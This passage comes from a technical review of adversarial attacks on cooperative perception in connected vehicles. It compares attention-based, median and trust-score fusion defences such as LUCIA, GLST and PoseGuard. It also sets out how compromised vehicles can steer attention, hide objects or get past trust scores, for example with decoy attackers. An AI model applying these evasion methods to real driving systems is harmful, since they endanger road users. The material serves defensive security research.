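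The same property explains why V2VAM performed best with 50 vehicles and no attack. Taking the maximum keeps evidence from a single vehicle at full strength, whether that evidence is true or false, while averaging over all 50 nearly erases it.

Wang and colleagues add that V2VAM's criss-cross attention may amplify local manipulation. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a partly overlapping team, suggests another cause. The team measured how much of the attacker's feature map has a nonzero gradient for hiding objects. On V2VAM it was 76.5% of the values, because later layers mix information from neighbouring cells. It was less than 1% on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, three systems for vehicles with different sensors or networks. These systems fuse each cell separately, using attention without trained parameters. An attack that follows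 the gradient can therefore alter most of V2VAM's map but only a few cells in the others.

V2VAM might thus be easier to attack mainly because the attacker can search more effectively. HetPoison, the attack in the same study, partly tests this. It uses a pre-trained network to produce the whole perturbation in one pass, including in cells with no gradient, and it has no attention term. Under the same relative budget, it reduced AP from 0.957 to 0.042 on V2VAM, from 0.946 to 0.652 on CoAlign and from 0.938 to 0.670 on AttFusion. V2VAM was still far weaker than the other two against an attack designed to overcome sparse gradients, so ease of search is probably not the only reason. The maximum remains a plausible cause, but no test removed it from V2VAM without changing anything else.

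### How the search method distorts comparisons

The results for HEAL show that a single attack may reveal little about a fusion rule. HEAL's AP was 0.866 without an attack. All the attacks below had the same budget.

| Method of choosing the perturbation | AP on HEAL |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.744 |
| Gradient search with the step rule of earlier attacks | 0.822 |
| Gradient search with steps fitted to each number | 0.373 |
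| HetPoison | 0.200 |

The usual gradient search did less damage to HEAL than random noise did, so a researcher who used only that method would have called HEAL robust. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, SOMBRA and several other earlier attacks used the same step rule, so differences between fusion models in those experiments may partly reflect how well the search worked on each model.

CodeFilling is a better test of what the fusion rule contributes, because it uses the same fusion and detection layers as HEAL and STAMP, but its vehicles send entries from a fixed codebook instead of arbitrary vectors. HetPoison reduced its AP only from 0.876 to 0.709. Even an attacker free to choose any codes reduced AP only to 0.686, compared with 0.200 on HEAL and 0.063 on STAMP. A perturbation added after the codebook step, where the attacker could not normally reach, reduced AP to about 0.4.

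All these cases used attention, but it did much less harm when the sender could not choose its vectors freely. This supports the view that the main weakness comes from the ego vehicle accepting whatever numbers it receives. Codebooks have their own drawbacks and may have weaknesses that this attack did not expose, so the result doesn't show that CodeFilling is safe.

Tests on V2X-Real support the same conclusion. Replacing the attacker's message with zeros lowered HEAL's AP only from 0.744 to 0.743, so the ego vehicle hardly needed that message. The altered message lowered AP to 0.290. An ego vehicle that trusts remote features can therefore lose far more than it gains from them, including detections it could have made alone.

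### What attention adds

The weakness can occur without attention. Attackers have deceived networks that use averages and message passing, as well as systems that share raw points. In groups of two or three vehicles, a compromised vehicle already contributes a large share of the fused vector, and it can increase its effect by sending larger values. PosePert worked better on V2VNet than on AttFusion.

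Attention contributes more to the weakness as the group grows. In Tu and colleagues' experiments with plain averaging, AP under attack rose from 0.009 with two vehicles to 0.418 with six, as the additional vehicles diluted the attacker's influence. SOMBRA's ablation and the attention shares among 50 vehicles indicate that an attacker that steers attention can avoid much of this dilution with a small perturbation.

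Most experiments are poorly suited to measuring this advantage. The groups in OPV2V are so small that averaging would barely dilute a compromised vehicle's influence, so attention has little protection to remove. The results for 50 vehicles come from a single simulated intersection. For the group sizes researchers usually test, replacing attention with an average would probably not remove the vulnerability and might make some attacks easier.

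A cleaner comparison would use the same feature network, detection layers and training data with three fusion rules: AttFusion's attention, a plain mean and an element-wise maximum. Each version would need training from scratch, because a detector trained on averages may fail on maxima even without an attack. Several training runs per rule would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

All the attacks should have the same limit on the total change to each number. Researchers should use both gradient search and a trained generator, so that a fusion rule doesn't seem robust only because the search was poor. On the attention version, they should run the attacks with and without an attention term. Repeating the tests with every vector scaled to the same length would separate the effect of magnitude from that of direction.

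Comparing the budget ε each version needs to hide the same objects would then distinguish the explanations. If attention is the main cause, the attention version should fail at a much smaller ε than the mean and maximum versions, even with two or three vehicles. If magnitude and trust are enough, all three versions should fail at a similar ε in small groups and differ only as more vehicles join. In that case, the required ε should rise roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles for the mean, logarithmically for attention, and hardly at all for the maximum.

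## Limits built into the fusion rule

A fusion rule can limit any one vehicle's influence on the result without identifying the compromised one. Such limits apply to every sender, so they also restrict uncompromised vehicles. They do the most harm in cells where only one vehicle can detect an object.

### Limiting vector length

The ego vehicle can choose a maximum length r and shrink any longer vector to that length before fusion, keeping its direction. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so no score can then be higher than r‖x_v‖/√C, however large the perturbation. A vehicle with weight α contributes a vector no longer than αr.

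In the worked example, where the ego vector is (2, 1, 0, 1), a compromised vehicle took 99.7% of the weight by sending (6, 3, 0, 3). With r = 3.5, that vector shrinks to just under half its length and gets 72.6% of the weight. The limit is more effective against an attacker that adds 100 to the third entry, where the ego vector has a zero. Without a limit, this attack raised the fused third entry from 0.212 to about 21. With the limit, the fused entry reaches only 0.39, because shrinking the whole vector also shrinks the entries that gave it a high weight. An attacker that divides the permitted length more carefully between gaining weight and changing the content can still raise the fused entry to about 1.2.

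A length limit r bounds the damage but still lets one vehicle take most of the weight. Setting r to the length of the ego vector would prevent that, because no neighbour could then score higher than the ego vehicle scores for itself. But the ego vector is probably short where the ego vehicle's view is blocked, so this rule would suppress the neighbours' evidence in the cells where the ego vehicle most needs it.

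A fixed r is hard to choose because honest vectors vary widely in length. In the heterogeneous systems that Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked, 79% to 91% of feature-map values were zero, while cells containing vehicles held values far above the average. A limit high enough to admit a real car's vector also lets a compromised vehicle place an equally strong false car on empty road.

Scaling every vector to the same length would remove any benefit an attacker gets from sending larger numbers, including those multiplied by 2 or 3 as in PosePert. It would also enlarge short vectors, making faint noise in an empty cell as strong as the signal from a car. A designer can avoid this by ignoring length when computing the attention scores but keeping it in the values.

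### Cosine similarity

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Using it as the score gives

s_j = (x_v · x_j) / ( τ ‖x_v‖ ‖x_j‖ )

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the weights respond to differences in direction. The ego vector points in exactly its own direction, so the ego vehicle's score for itself is 1/τ, the highest possible. No neighbour can get more weight than the ego vehicle, and since the weights sum to one, no neighbour can get more than half.

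The limit is lower if other vehicles also take part. The worst case is a compromised vehicle that matches the ego vector's direction while all the honest neighbours point the opposite way. Its weight is then

α_a ≤ 1 / ( 2 + (N − 2) e^(−2/τ) )

If the features contain no negative numbers, no cosine can be below 0, and the exponent becomes −1/τ. The table gives the resulting limits.

| Vehicles in the cell | τ = 1, any features | τ = 1, no negative numbers | τ = 0.1, any features |
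|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.422 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.322 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.500 |

With τ = 1, the compromised vehicle in the worked example can raise its weight only from 0.340 to 0.353, however long its vector is. However, attention can then hardly distinguish between vehicles. No weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, and the fused vector is often close to a plain average. At τ = 0.1, attention distinguishes sharply between vehicles again, but the only guarantee is the general limit of one half.

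A low temperature τ also worsens attention's bias toward resemblance. In the hidden-car example, AttFusion gives the only vehicle that sees the car 6.3% of the weight. Cosine scores give that vehicle 17.4% at τ = 1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.1.

Many transformers use a similar step, a normalisation layer called RMSNorm. Castin and colleagues point out that it in effect projects each vector onto a sphere before attention. If AttFusion used RMSNorm without trained scaling, its scores would equal cosine scores with τ = 1/√C. With 256 numbers per cell (C = 256), τ would be about 0.06, so a compromised vehicle could get almost half the weight.

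The one-half limit assumes that query and key are the same vector, as in AttFusion. If a network computes them with different trained matrices, the ego vehicle's key may match its own query poorly while the attacker's key matches it perfectly. With five vehicles and τ = 1, this raises the limit from 0.416 to 0.649. If several vehicles are compromised, each can match the ego vehicle's weight, so k of them can together hold up to k/(k + 1) of the total.

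### Capping the weight

The ego vehicle can also cap each neighbour's weight at some value w after the softmax. As before, let m be the weighted average of the vectors from everyone except the compromised vehicle. The fused vector is m + α_a(x_a − m), so the cap guarantees

‖x_fused − m‖ ≤ w ‖x_a − m‖

This holds for any score function, with or without trained matrices. The rule must also specify which vehicles receive the weight above the cap. Giving it all to the ego vehicle creates a new attack. Suppose the ego vehicle's view is blocked and an honest neighbour sees a car. A compromised vehicle sends a vector with a huge score, which reduces everyone else's weight to almost zero. With w = 0.25, the cap then moves about 0.75 of the weight from the compromised vehicle to the ego vehicle, and the neighbour's evidence still has almost no weight.

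Dividing the excess among the other vehicles in proportion to their existing weights avoids this. The ratios between those weights stay the same, so the compromised vehicle can't change m. If the added weight takes an honest neighbour over the cap, the ego vehicle has to repeat the step, and m may then change slightly.

A weight cap gives little protection without a length limit, because the right-hand side of the inequality grows with the attacker's vector. A vehicle whose weight is at the cap can produce any target U by sending m + (U − m)/w. With w = 0.1 and zeros from everyone else, it can create the car vector (3, 1, 0, 1) by sending (30, 10, 0, 10). Cosine scores have the same weakness if the values keep their original lengths. If weight is capped at w and length at r, any two vectors are at most 2r apart, so the fused vector stays within 2rw of m.

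The cap also limits the weight of honest vehicles with useful information. In the earlier example with trained matrices, attention correctly gave 0.909 of the weight to the one vehicle that saw the hidden car. If the values are the original vectors, a cap of 0.25 reduces the fused evidence for the car from 2.73 to 0.75. The detector would need retraining to recognise a car from such a weak signal.

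Training can also encourage a network to spread its attention, but it does not impose a limit. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that image models rely on a few image patches, and that noise can completely change which ones. They pooled information from neighbouring patches and penalised the network when different outputs relied on the same inputs. On one model, these changes lowered the error score on corrupted images from 46.1 to 43.7 and raised accuracy on clean images from 83.9% to 84.3%. In fusion, a similar penalty might make it harder for one vehicle to dominate every cell, as SOMBRA tries to do. But the penalty applies only during training, so an attacker can still send a vector with an unusually high score afterwards.

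Penalising attention for being sensitive to changes in its scores could backfire. Yudin and colleagues trained image models with such a penalty, and the models' accuracy under attack improved. Their bound on the softmax's sensitivity is a(1 − a + b), where a is the largest weight and b the second largest. For three vehicles, the bound is 0.33 when the weights are equal and 0 when one vehicle has all the weight. A penalty based on this bound would therefore favour giving one vehicle all the weight, which is what an attacker wants.

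### Medians and other robust averages

Robust averages replace the weighted sum with a rule that a minority of extreme vectors can't move far:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each number in the vector. If fewer than half the vehicles are compromised, every fused number stays within the range of the honest values.
- The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values for each number and averages the rest. It gives the same guarantee against up to k compromised vehicles, but needs more than 2k participants.
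- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. With two honest vehicles and one compromised one, it stays within 2d of the midpoint between the honest vectors, where d is the distance between them.

None of these needs a length limit. In the worked example, the median of the three honest vectors is (1, 1, 0, 1). If the third vehicle sends (6, 3, 0, 3) instead, the median becomes (2, 1, 0, 1), which is the ego vector. If it adds 100 to its third entry, the fused third entry rises only from 0 to 1, which is the honest neighbour's value. A compromised vehicle can still choose where the result falls between the honest values, so it has the most influence where honest vehicles disagree.

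With only two vehicles, the median equals the mean and offers no protection. This matters for OPV2V, where groups average fewer than three vehicles. The geometric median also needs an iterative calculation in each of about 100,000 cells for every frame.

The best evidence on vehicles is still the 2021 test by Tu and colleagues, which used a network without attention. In that test, a median withstood one compromised vehicle among four or six better than a mean did, but it was slightly less accurate when there was no attack.

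A non-exhaustive search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 of medians or trimmed means in vehicle fusion. Recent reviews also mostly cover other kinds of defence. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) list only defences that detect suspicious vehicles or estimate how far to trust them. Zhang, Zhang and Mao mostly compare defences that measure distances or inconsistencies between features. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), the survey by Hu and colleagues, calls robust aggregation a core system requirement, but its examples mainly identify malicious vehicles or reduce their weight.

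### Robust attention in image and language models

Researchers have combined robust averages with attention in other fields. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces median-of-means attention, which draws several random subsets of the inputs and computes each subset's average similarity to the query. It then applies ordinary attention only to the subset with the median similarity.

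On a language task, the attack replaced selected words with a meaningless one. Under this attack, the new rule lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 74.56 to 52.14. It raised perplexity slightly on clean text, from 34.29 to 34.68, because the model no longer used all the words. Gains on images were smaller. The rule raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 41.84% to 43.78% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 72.23% to 71.94%.

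The method suits long sequences but could be dangerous in a small group of vehicles. If three vehicles each form their own subset, the median subset is whichever neighbour resembles the ego vehicle more, because the ego vehicle is most similar to itself. That neighbour gets all the weight, so a compromised vehicle only has to resemble the ego vehicle more closely than the honest neighbour does.

Two other methods in the same study reduce the weight of outliers instead of dropping inputs. The better one outperformed the standard model on both clean text (32.18) and attacked text (54.97). In fusion, however, the only vehicle with a clear view might also look like an outlier.

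*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attention rules on small image datasets. Sigmoid attention turns each score into a weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. Doubly stochastic attention makes the weights each input gives sum to one, and also the weights each input receives. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The corruption was artificial fog.

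| Attention rule | Clean images | Fog in testing only | Fog in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.6% | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| Sigmoid | 87.3% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Cosine | 88.9% | 64.0% | 81.9% |
| Doubly stochastic | 88.0% | 67.2% | 84.0% |

Doubly stochastic attention lost the least accuracy in most of the tests, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, softmax and cosine attention lost less when fog appeared only in testing. Fog degraded the images, but no attacker tried to exploit the attention rule, so these results provide little evidence about hostile vehicles. The cosine version also had no softmax, so the limit of one half does not apply to it.

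In theory, doubly stochastic attention limits a neighbour's influence when query and key are the same vector, as in AttFusion. The weights each vehicle assigns and the weights it receives must both sum to one, which cancels the advantage of a long vector and makes the weights depend only on the distances between vectors. No neighbour can get more than half of the weight the ego vehicle assigns. With two vehicles, a neighbour that sent three times the worked example's ego vector would receive 99.75% of the weight under softmax but only 0.25% under this rule. Trained query and key matrices would remove the guarantee, and an honest vehicle whose vector differs greatly from the others would also lose nearly all its weight.

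### The single honest witness

Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. The ego vehicle and one neighbour can't see the pedestrian, but a second neighbour can. One number in the feature vector represents the evidence for a pedestrian, and the three vehicles supply 0, 0 and 3 for it.

| Fusion rule | Fused evidence for the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end | 0 |
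| Geometric median, if the other two vectors are identical | 0 |
| Neighbour's weight capped at 0.25 | at most 0.75 |
| Plain average | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 |

Now suppose there is no pedestrian and the second neighbour is compromised. It sends the same vector as before, so the three numbers are again 0, 0 and 3. Any rule that works only from these vectors must give the same result in both cases. The median removes both the real pedestrian and the forged one, while the maximum keeps both. Changing the cap or the detector's threshold only changes whether the ego vehicle misses the real pedestrian or accepts the forged one.

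A trimmed mean that can withstand k compromised vehicles also discards evidence that only k honest vehicles have. For example, if one vehicle has a clear view of a pedestrian and four have blocked views, dropping the highest and lowest values leaves only zeros, so the fused value is 0. Adding vehicles helps only if more of them can see the pedestrian.

A median can even discard what the ego vehicle's own sensors detect. If only the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian and two honest neighbours have their view blocked, the numbers are 3, 0 and 0. The median is again 0, which is worse than the ego vehicle's result without fusion. A cap of w on each neighbour's weight avoids this problem, because the ego vehicle keeps at least 1 − (N − 1)w of the total weight. With three vehicles and w = 0.25, that is half.

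The rule could count only vehicles that have a clear view of the cell. Liu and colleagues propose a defence that treats a sender's failure to report an object as evidence that the object is absent only if the sender declares that it can see that location. Excluding the two blocked vehicles would preserve the detection of the real pedestrian, but it would also leave the second neighbour as the only source, so no other vehicle could contradict a forged pedestrian. A compromised vehicle could also lie about which locations it can see, since each sender makes its own declarations.

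If the only participant that can see a pedestrian is compromised, it can hide the pedestrian by sending the features of empty road. On the real-world recordings of V2X-Real, every attack that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested erased 80% to 100% of the objects that only the compromised participant had detected. Limiting that participant's influence cannot restore evidence that no other participant has. The researchers say the main next step for defences is to check features beyond the ego vehicle's line of sight.

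Limits on influence could better protect objects that the ego vehicle detects itself. In simulations with two fusion models, HetPoison, the trained attack from the same study, erased 39% and 51% of the objects that only the ego vehicle's LiDAR had detected. A length limit combined with a weight cap targets this damage by restricting how far received features can override the ego vehicle's own. Nobody appears to have tested how many of these objects it would save.

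### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the fusion rule and changes the network around it. In each training step, an attack looks for the most harmful perturbation within the budget, and the network then adjusts its parameters to detect objects correctly anyway:

minimise over θ: the average of max_{|δ| ≤ ε} loss(θ, δ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The feature network can learn to produce vectors that are harder to imitate or cancel out, and the detection layers can learn to ignore patterns typical of attacks. Neither change adds computation while the vehicle is driving, and unlike a weight cap, neither automatically suppresses a detection reported by only one vehicle.

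In experiments by Tu and colleagues, adversarial training protected better than any change to the averaging rule, though less well when several compromised vehicles cooperated. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, notes that the method increases the computation needed for training and does not work against unfamiliar attackers. *Among Us* (2023), which introduced a defence based on agreement between vehicles, similarly objects that adversarial training requires knowledge of the attackers.

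The training gives no guarantee because it never finds the true maximum in the formula. It uses the worst perturbation its search finds, and that search can be poor. On HEAL, the usual gradient search did less damage than random noise, so training against it would have exposed the network to weak attacks.

A trained generator such as HetPoison could quickly supply stronger examples for adversarial training. It took 6 to 16 minutes to train and about 2 milliseconds per frame to run, while the most thorough gradient search took 2 to 29 seconds per frame. But the network would still be prepared only for attacks similar to those the generator produces. Wang and colleagues did not include adversarial training in their tests of SOMBRA, so its effect on attention steering is still unknown.

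Better training examples would not solve the problem of verifying an object that only one vehicle reports. PosePert's false car comes from the ordinary feature network, so its features can closely resemble those of a real car. A detector trained to reject such features whenever only one vehicle sends them would also reject a real car that only one vehicle can see.

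## Trust scores that reduce a vehicle's attention weight

A trust score lets the ego vehicle restrict a suspicious neighbour more than the others, whereas a length limit or a weight cap restricts every neighbour equally. The ego vehicle estimates from the messages how far to trust each sender and scales that sender's attention weight accordingly. Honest vehicles keep their influence as long as the estimates are right.

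### How LUCIA computes trust

Wang and colleagues published a defence called LUCIA together with the SOMBRA attack. It changes only the attention step, so it needs no retraining and no extra radio messages. It assumes that honest vehicles on the same streets produce similar feature maps, so a map unlike all the others is suspicious.

The ego vehicle first shrinks each feature map by averaging neighbouring cells, with a pooling factor of 32, and normalises the result. This makes the comparison cheaper and less sensitive to small position errors. Call vehicle i's reduced map P_i. The ego vehicle then adds up the L1 distances, or sums of absolute differences, between P_i and every other vehicle's map:

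D_i = ‖P_i − P_1‖₁ + … + ‖P_i − P_N‖₁

A softmax turns these totals into shares of distrust, and the trust score is whatever remains:

T_i = 1 − exp(D_i) / ( exp(D_1) + … + exp(D_N) )

Finally, trust enters the attention formula twice, once before the softmax and once after it:

α_j = T_j exp(T_j s_j) / ( T_1 exp(T_1 s_1) + … + T_N exp(T_N s_N) )

Each vehicle, including the ego vehicle, has one trust score for the whole map. In the worked example where the compromised vehicle raised its score to 3, suppose its reduced map is 3 units from each of the other two, which are 1 unit apart.

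| Vehicle | Total distance | Trust | Score | Weight without trust | Weight with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 4 | 0.893 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.694 |
| Honest neighbour | 4 | 0.893 | 2 | 0.155 | 0.284 |
| Compromised vehicle | 6 | 0.213 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.021 |

Both multiplications are necessary. If trust scaled only the scores, a vehicle with zero trust would have a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it would still get a third of the weight in any cell where the ego vector is zero. If trust scaled only the finished weights, a vehicle could compensate for low trust with a moderately higher score. A vehicle with a trust of 0.1 would need a score of 5.3 to match a fully trusted vehicle that scores 3, whereas under LUCIA it needs 53.

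### LUCIA and ROBOSAC against SOMBRA

Wang and colleagues compared LUCIA with ROBOSAC, the defence from *Among Us*, which tries random groups of vehicles until one group's detections roughly match the ego vehicle's own. They gave ROBOSAC the true number of attackers and ten tries per frame. The table shows how often the ego vehicle still detected the object that the SOMBRA attack was meant to hide.

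| Fusion model | In line of sight, ROBOSAC | In line of sight, LUCIA | Out of sight, ROBOSAC | Out of sight, LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 3.7% | 94.0% | 1.5% | 52.8% |
| CoAlign | 3.2% | 94.9% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Where2comm | 81.7% | 94.7% | 41.2% | 71.9% |
| V2VAM | 7.1% | 85.9% | 2.4% | 37.7% |

ROBOSAC mostly failed, because one missing car hardly changes the list of detected objects. It did better on Where2comm, probably because SOMBRA also removed many other detections there, which made the attack easier to notice.

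LUCIA was much less effective for objects outside the ego vehicle's line of sight. Suppressing the compromised vehicle's input removes its false evidence, but the system can detect the object again only if an uncompromised neighbouring vehicle can see it.

The defence also reduced overall accuracy. On AttFusion, SOMBRA's targeted attack left average precision (AP) at 0.90 without a defence, since it hid only one object. With LUCIA, AP was 0.84, because the ego vehicle lost all the accurate information in the compromised vehicle's map. AP was also 0.84 when the attacker tried to hide every object, and when it used an older attack that hides and invents objects at random. This suggests that LUCIA excluded the attacker's message completely. Wang and colleagues report a trust score of 0 for the attacker and 1 for every other vehicle.

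Against mass removal, LUCIA kept AP between 0.82 and 0.85 on the four models, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for ROBOSAC. LUCIA also had a lower object removal rate on every model except V2VAM, where its rate was 19.1% and ROBOSAC's was 13.0%. On the test vehicle's computer, LUCIA added about 1 millisecond per frame. ROBOSAC added between 0.3 and 1 second, which is too slow for a system that must finish within 100 milliseconds.

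### An attacker that copies the ego vehicle

Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that had the ego vehicle's exact feature map from the current frame, which a real attacker could not obtain in time. The attacker sent a copy of that map with a perturbation built in ten steps of 0.01. LUCIA still kept the target visible in 86.7% of frames on AttFusion, 87.5% on CoAlign and 90.4% on Where2comm, but only 55.7% on V2VAM. When the attacker tried to hide everything, V2VAM's AP fell to 0.42.

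Wang and colleagues again blame V2VAM's criss-cross attention and its use of the maximum across vehicles. The maximum is a particular problem for trust scores because they can only lower a vehicle's share of an average.

The good results on the other models are surprising, because copying the ego vehicle should be an effective way to gain trust. With three vehicles, both neighbours' totals include the distance between the two of them, so it cancels out when we compare them:

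D_attacker − D_honest = ‖P_ego − P_attacker‖₁ − ‖P_ego − P_honest‖₁

The neighbour whose map differs more from the ego vehicle's gets less trust. An attacker that starts with an exact copy of the ego vehicle's map starts at a distance of zero, so it becomes the less trusted neighbour only if its perturbation makes its map differ from the ego vehicle's more than the honest neighbour's does.

On AttFusion, the adaptive attacker's average trust was below 0.001, so its perturbation must usually have moved its feature map far from the ego vehicle's. One likely reason is that SOMBRA alters the whole map, and many small changes add up to a large distance. The published description mentions no term in the attacker's objective that limits this distance. If the attacker's map stayed closer to the ego vehicle's than the honest neighbour's does, the attacker would receive more trust, and LUCIA might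 suppress the honest neighbour instead. The test therefore shows that LUCIA resists one adaptive attack, but an attack that limits the distance could do better.

The same equation shows that LUCIA shares attention's preference for resemblance, so an honest neighbour with a very different view loses trust.

### Two vehicles, or two attackers

The shares in a softmax sum to one, so LUCIA's N trust scores always sum to N − 1. The total reduction in trust is therefore one, whether the group contains no attackers or several.

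With two vehicles, each one's total distance is its distance to the other, so the totals are equal and both vehicles always get a trust of one half, whichever one is wrong. The rule only halves both attention scores, which makes the attention weights less sensitive to the difference between the scores. If the compromised vehicle sends (6, 3, 0, 3) to an ego vehicle with the vector (2, 1, 0, 1), the compromised vehicle's weight falls from 99.8% to 95.3%.

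This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the attacker's trust was 0 and every other vehicle's was 1 in all evaluations. OPV2V averages fewer than three vehicles per frame, so some frames must contain only two. Either the measurements excluded those frames, or the code differs from the published formula.

Two attackers that are equally far from everyone else split the unit of distrust, so each keeps a trust of about one half, and four would each keep three quarters. Suppose a fourth vehicle joins the worked example, and two attackers both send (6, 3, 0, 3) while the ego vehicle and the honest neighbour have full trust. The attackers' scores fall from 9 to 4.5, but together they still take 77% of the weight.

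Two attackers could do even better if one sent obvious nonsense as a decoy while the other hid a car. If the decoy's total distance is 5 units larger than its partner's, the decoy receives 99% of the distrust and the partner is left with a trust of 0.99. In a group of three, two attackers could instead send nearly identical maps, which would make the ego vehicle the outlier and reduce the trust it places in its own sensors.

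In 2026, He and colleagues tested LUCIA with several attackers, using Where2comm and the Pretend Benign attack. This attack concentrates its changes where the ego vehicle cannot easily check them. The table gives AP at a required overlap of 0.5. AP was 0.91 without an attack.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
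| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but barely worked against two. Under a standard gradient attack, its average precision (AP) fell from 0.85 with one attacker to 0.05 with two. In the two-attacker Pretend Benign test, LUCIA assigned an average trust score of 0.62 to the attackers and 0.68 to honest vehicles.

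He and colleagues attribute the collapse to a false consensus, in which the attackers' maps resemble each other and so appear reliable. That may contribute, but the formula can produce the collapse without it, because two attackers with dissimilar maps would still have to share the single unit of distrust. The attackers in these tests worked independently, so a coordinated pair might do more damage.

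### Three kinds of evidence in GLST

GLST, the defence that He and colleagues propose, computes three trust scores for each vehicle and adds them up. Its global score works much like LUCIA's. It takes a vehicle's average L1 distance d_i to the others, after pooling and normalisation, and compares it with the largest such distance in the group:

t_global = 1 − d_i / d_max

This replaces the softmax, so two equally distant attackers each get a score of 0 instead of 0.5. GLST also protects the ego vehicle by setting its distance equal to the smallest in the group.

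The local score looks only at selected cells. The ego vehicle picks cells that are among the 30% where its detector is least certain and also among the 30% where its own features are strongest. In each of these cells, it measures how far a vehicle's vector is from a reference vector. In groups of up to three vehicles, the reference is the ego vector. In larger groups, it is an average weighted by the global scores. GLST combines the mean deviation (70%) with the 90th percentile (30%), so that a few large changes cannot hide in a good average. It repeats this at three resolutions and averages the results into a_i. The score is then

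t_local = exp(−β a_i / a_max)

where β sets how quickly trust falls.

The structural score compares the overall pattern in the same cells. It strings a vehicle's pooled features there into one long vector, computes the cosine with the ego vehicle's equivalent, and converts the difference u_i = (1 − cosine)/2 into trust with a similar exponential. The final trust and weight are

t_i = 0.3 t_global + 0.5 t_local + 0.2 t_struct

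α_i' = t_i α_i / ( t_1 α_1 + … + t_N α_N )

He and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them so that one unreliable low score cannot silence an honest vehicle.

With two attackers, GLST kept AP at 0.79. It gave honest vehicles about 14 times the average trust it gave attackers (0.317 versus 0.023), whereas LUCIA gave both almost equal trust. Removing any of the three scores made GLST worse against two attackers, and removing the local score did the most harm at a required overlap of 0.7.

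GLST compares each vehicle with the worst one in the group, so some vehicle always scores badly. With two vehicles, the only neighbour has the largest deviation whatever it sends, so its global score is 0 and its other two scores are at their minimum. GLST therefore resolves the two-vehicle tie in favour of the ego vehicle, but it penalises an honest neighbour as much as a compromised one.

GLST also applies trust only after the softmax. By the odds rule, an attacker can cancel a trust ratio of 1 to 14 by raising its attention score by about 2.6, as long as this does not lower its trust further. In Where2comm, the attacker can also report false confidence. Pretend Benign is not explicitly designed to capture attention, so these tests do not show how GLST would perform against SOMBRA.

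The choice of cells creates another gap. Where the ego vehicle's view is blocked, its features are probably weak, so the local and structural scores exclude those cells and only the global score covers them. Lin and colleagues, who designed Pretend Benign, call the general problem a verification asymmetry, because the most valuable messages are also the hardest for the ego vehicle to check.

He and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade GLST. Their attackers knew the perception model but optimised the same objectives with or without the defence. The four-attacker results also need caution because most OPV2V frames contain too few vehicles for four attackers and an honest ego vehicle. He and colleagues do not explain which frames they used.

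### Small changes and PoseGuard

A trust score based on the whole map can miss an attack on one small part of it. PosePert, which moves a detected car a short distance, changes about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 cells. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran it against LUCIA on AttFusion, the average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, which had almost no effect on the attention weights.

Their version of LUCIA measured each vehicle's distance to the ego vehicle instead of its total distance to all the others, so the exact values might differ under the original formula, but the original would have the same difficulty. If its pooling factor of 32 applies in each direction, every pooled cell averages a block of 1,024 original cells. Even if all 50 altered cells fell into one block, they would make up only about 5% of it.

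PoseGuard, the defence that Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose, makes the comparison around individual objects. It works in three stages:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close enough to the ego vehicle's planned path to affect its driving.
2. For each of these, it compares the detection from the fused map with the one from the ego vehicle's own sensors. If the boxes overlap enough and their centres are close, it accepts the object.
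3. For the remaining objects, it cuts the area around the box out of every vehicle's feature map and computes the L1 distances between these pieces. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold that 95% of unattacked cases stay below.

Restricting the comparison to the box made the attack stand out three to nine times more clearly from normal variation. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, first for PosePert's simulated car at its normal strength and then for the full attack, which includes scaling and the learned correction.

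| Model and data | PoseGuard, unscaled attack | PoseGuard, full attack | LUCIA, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 9.3% | 96.0% | 7.7% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 15.0% | 99.3% | 10.3% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 10.0% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 9.0% | 80.5% | 6.5% |

PoseGuard detects the full attack well, but it mostly responds to unusually strong features. An attacker that omits scaling and the learned correction still succeeds in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detects only 9% to 15% of such attacks. On the real-world recordings, scaling alone hardly helped the attack but raised the detection rate from 9% to 68%, so a careful attacker would have little reason to use scaling.

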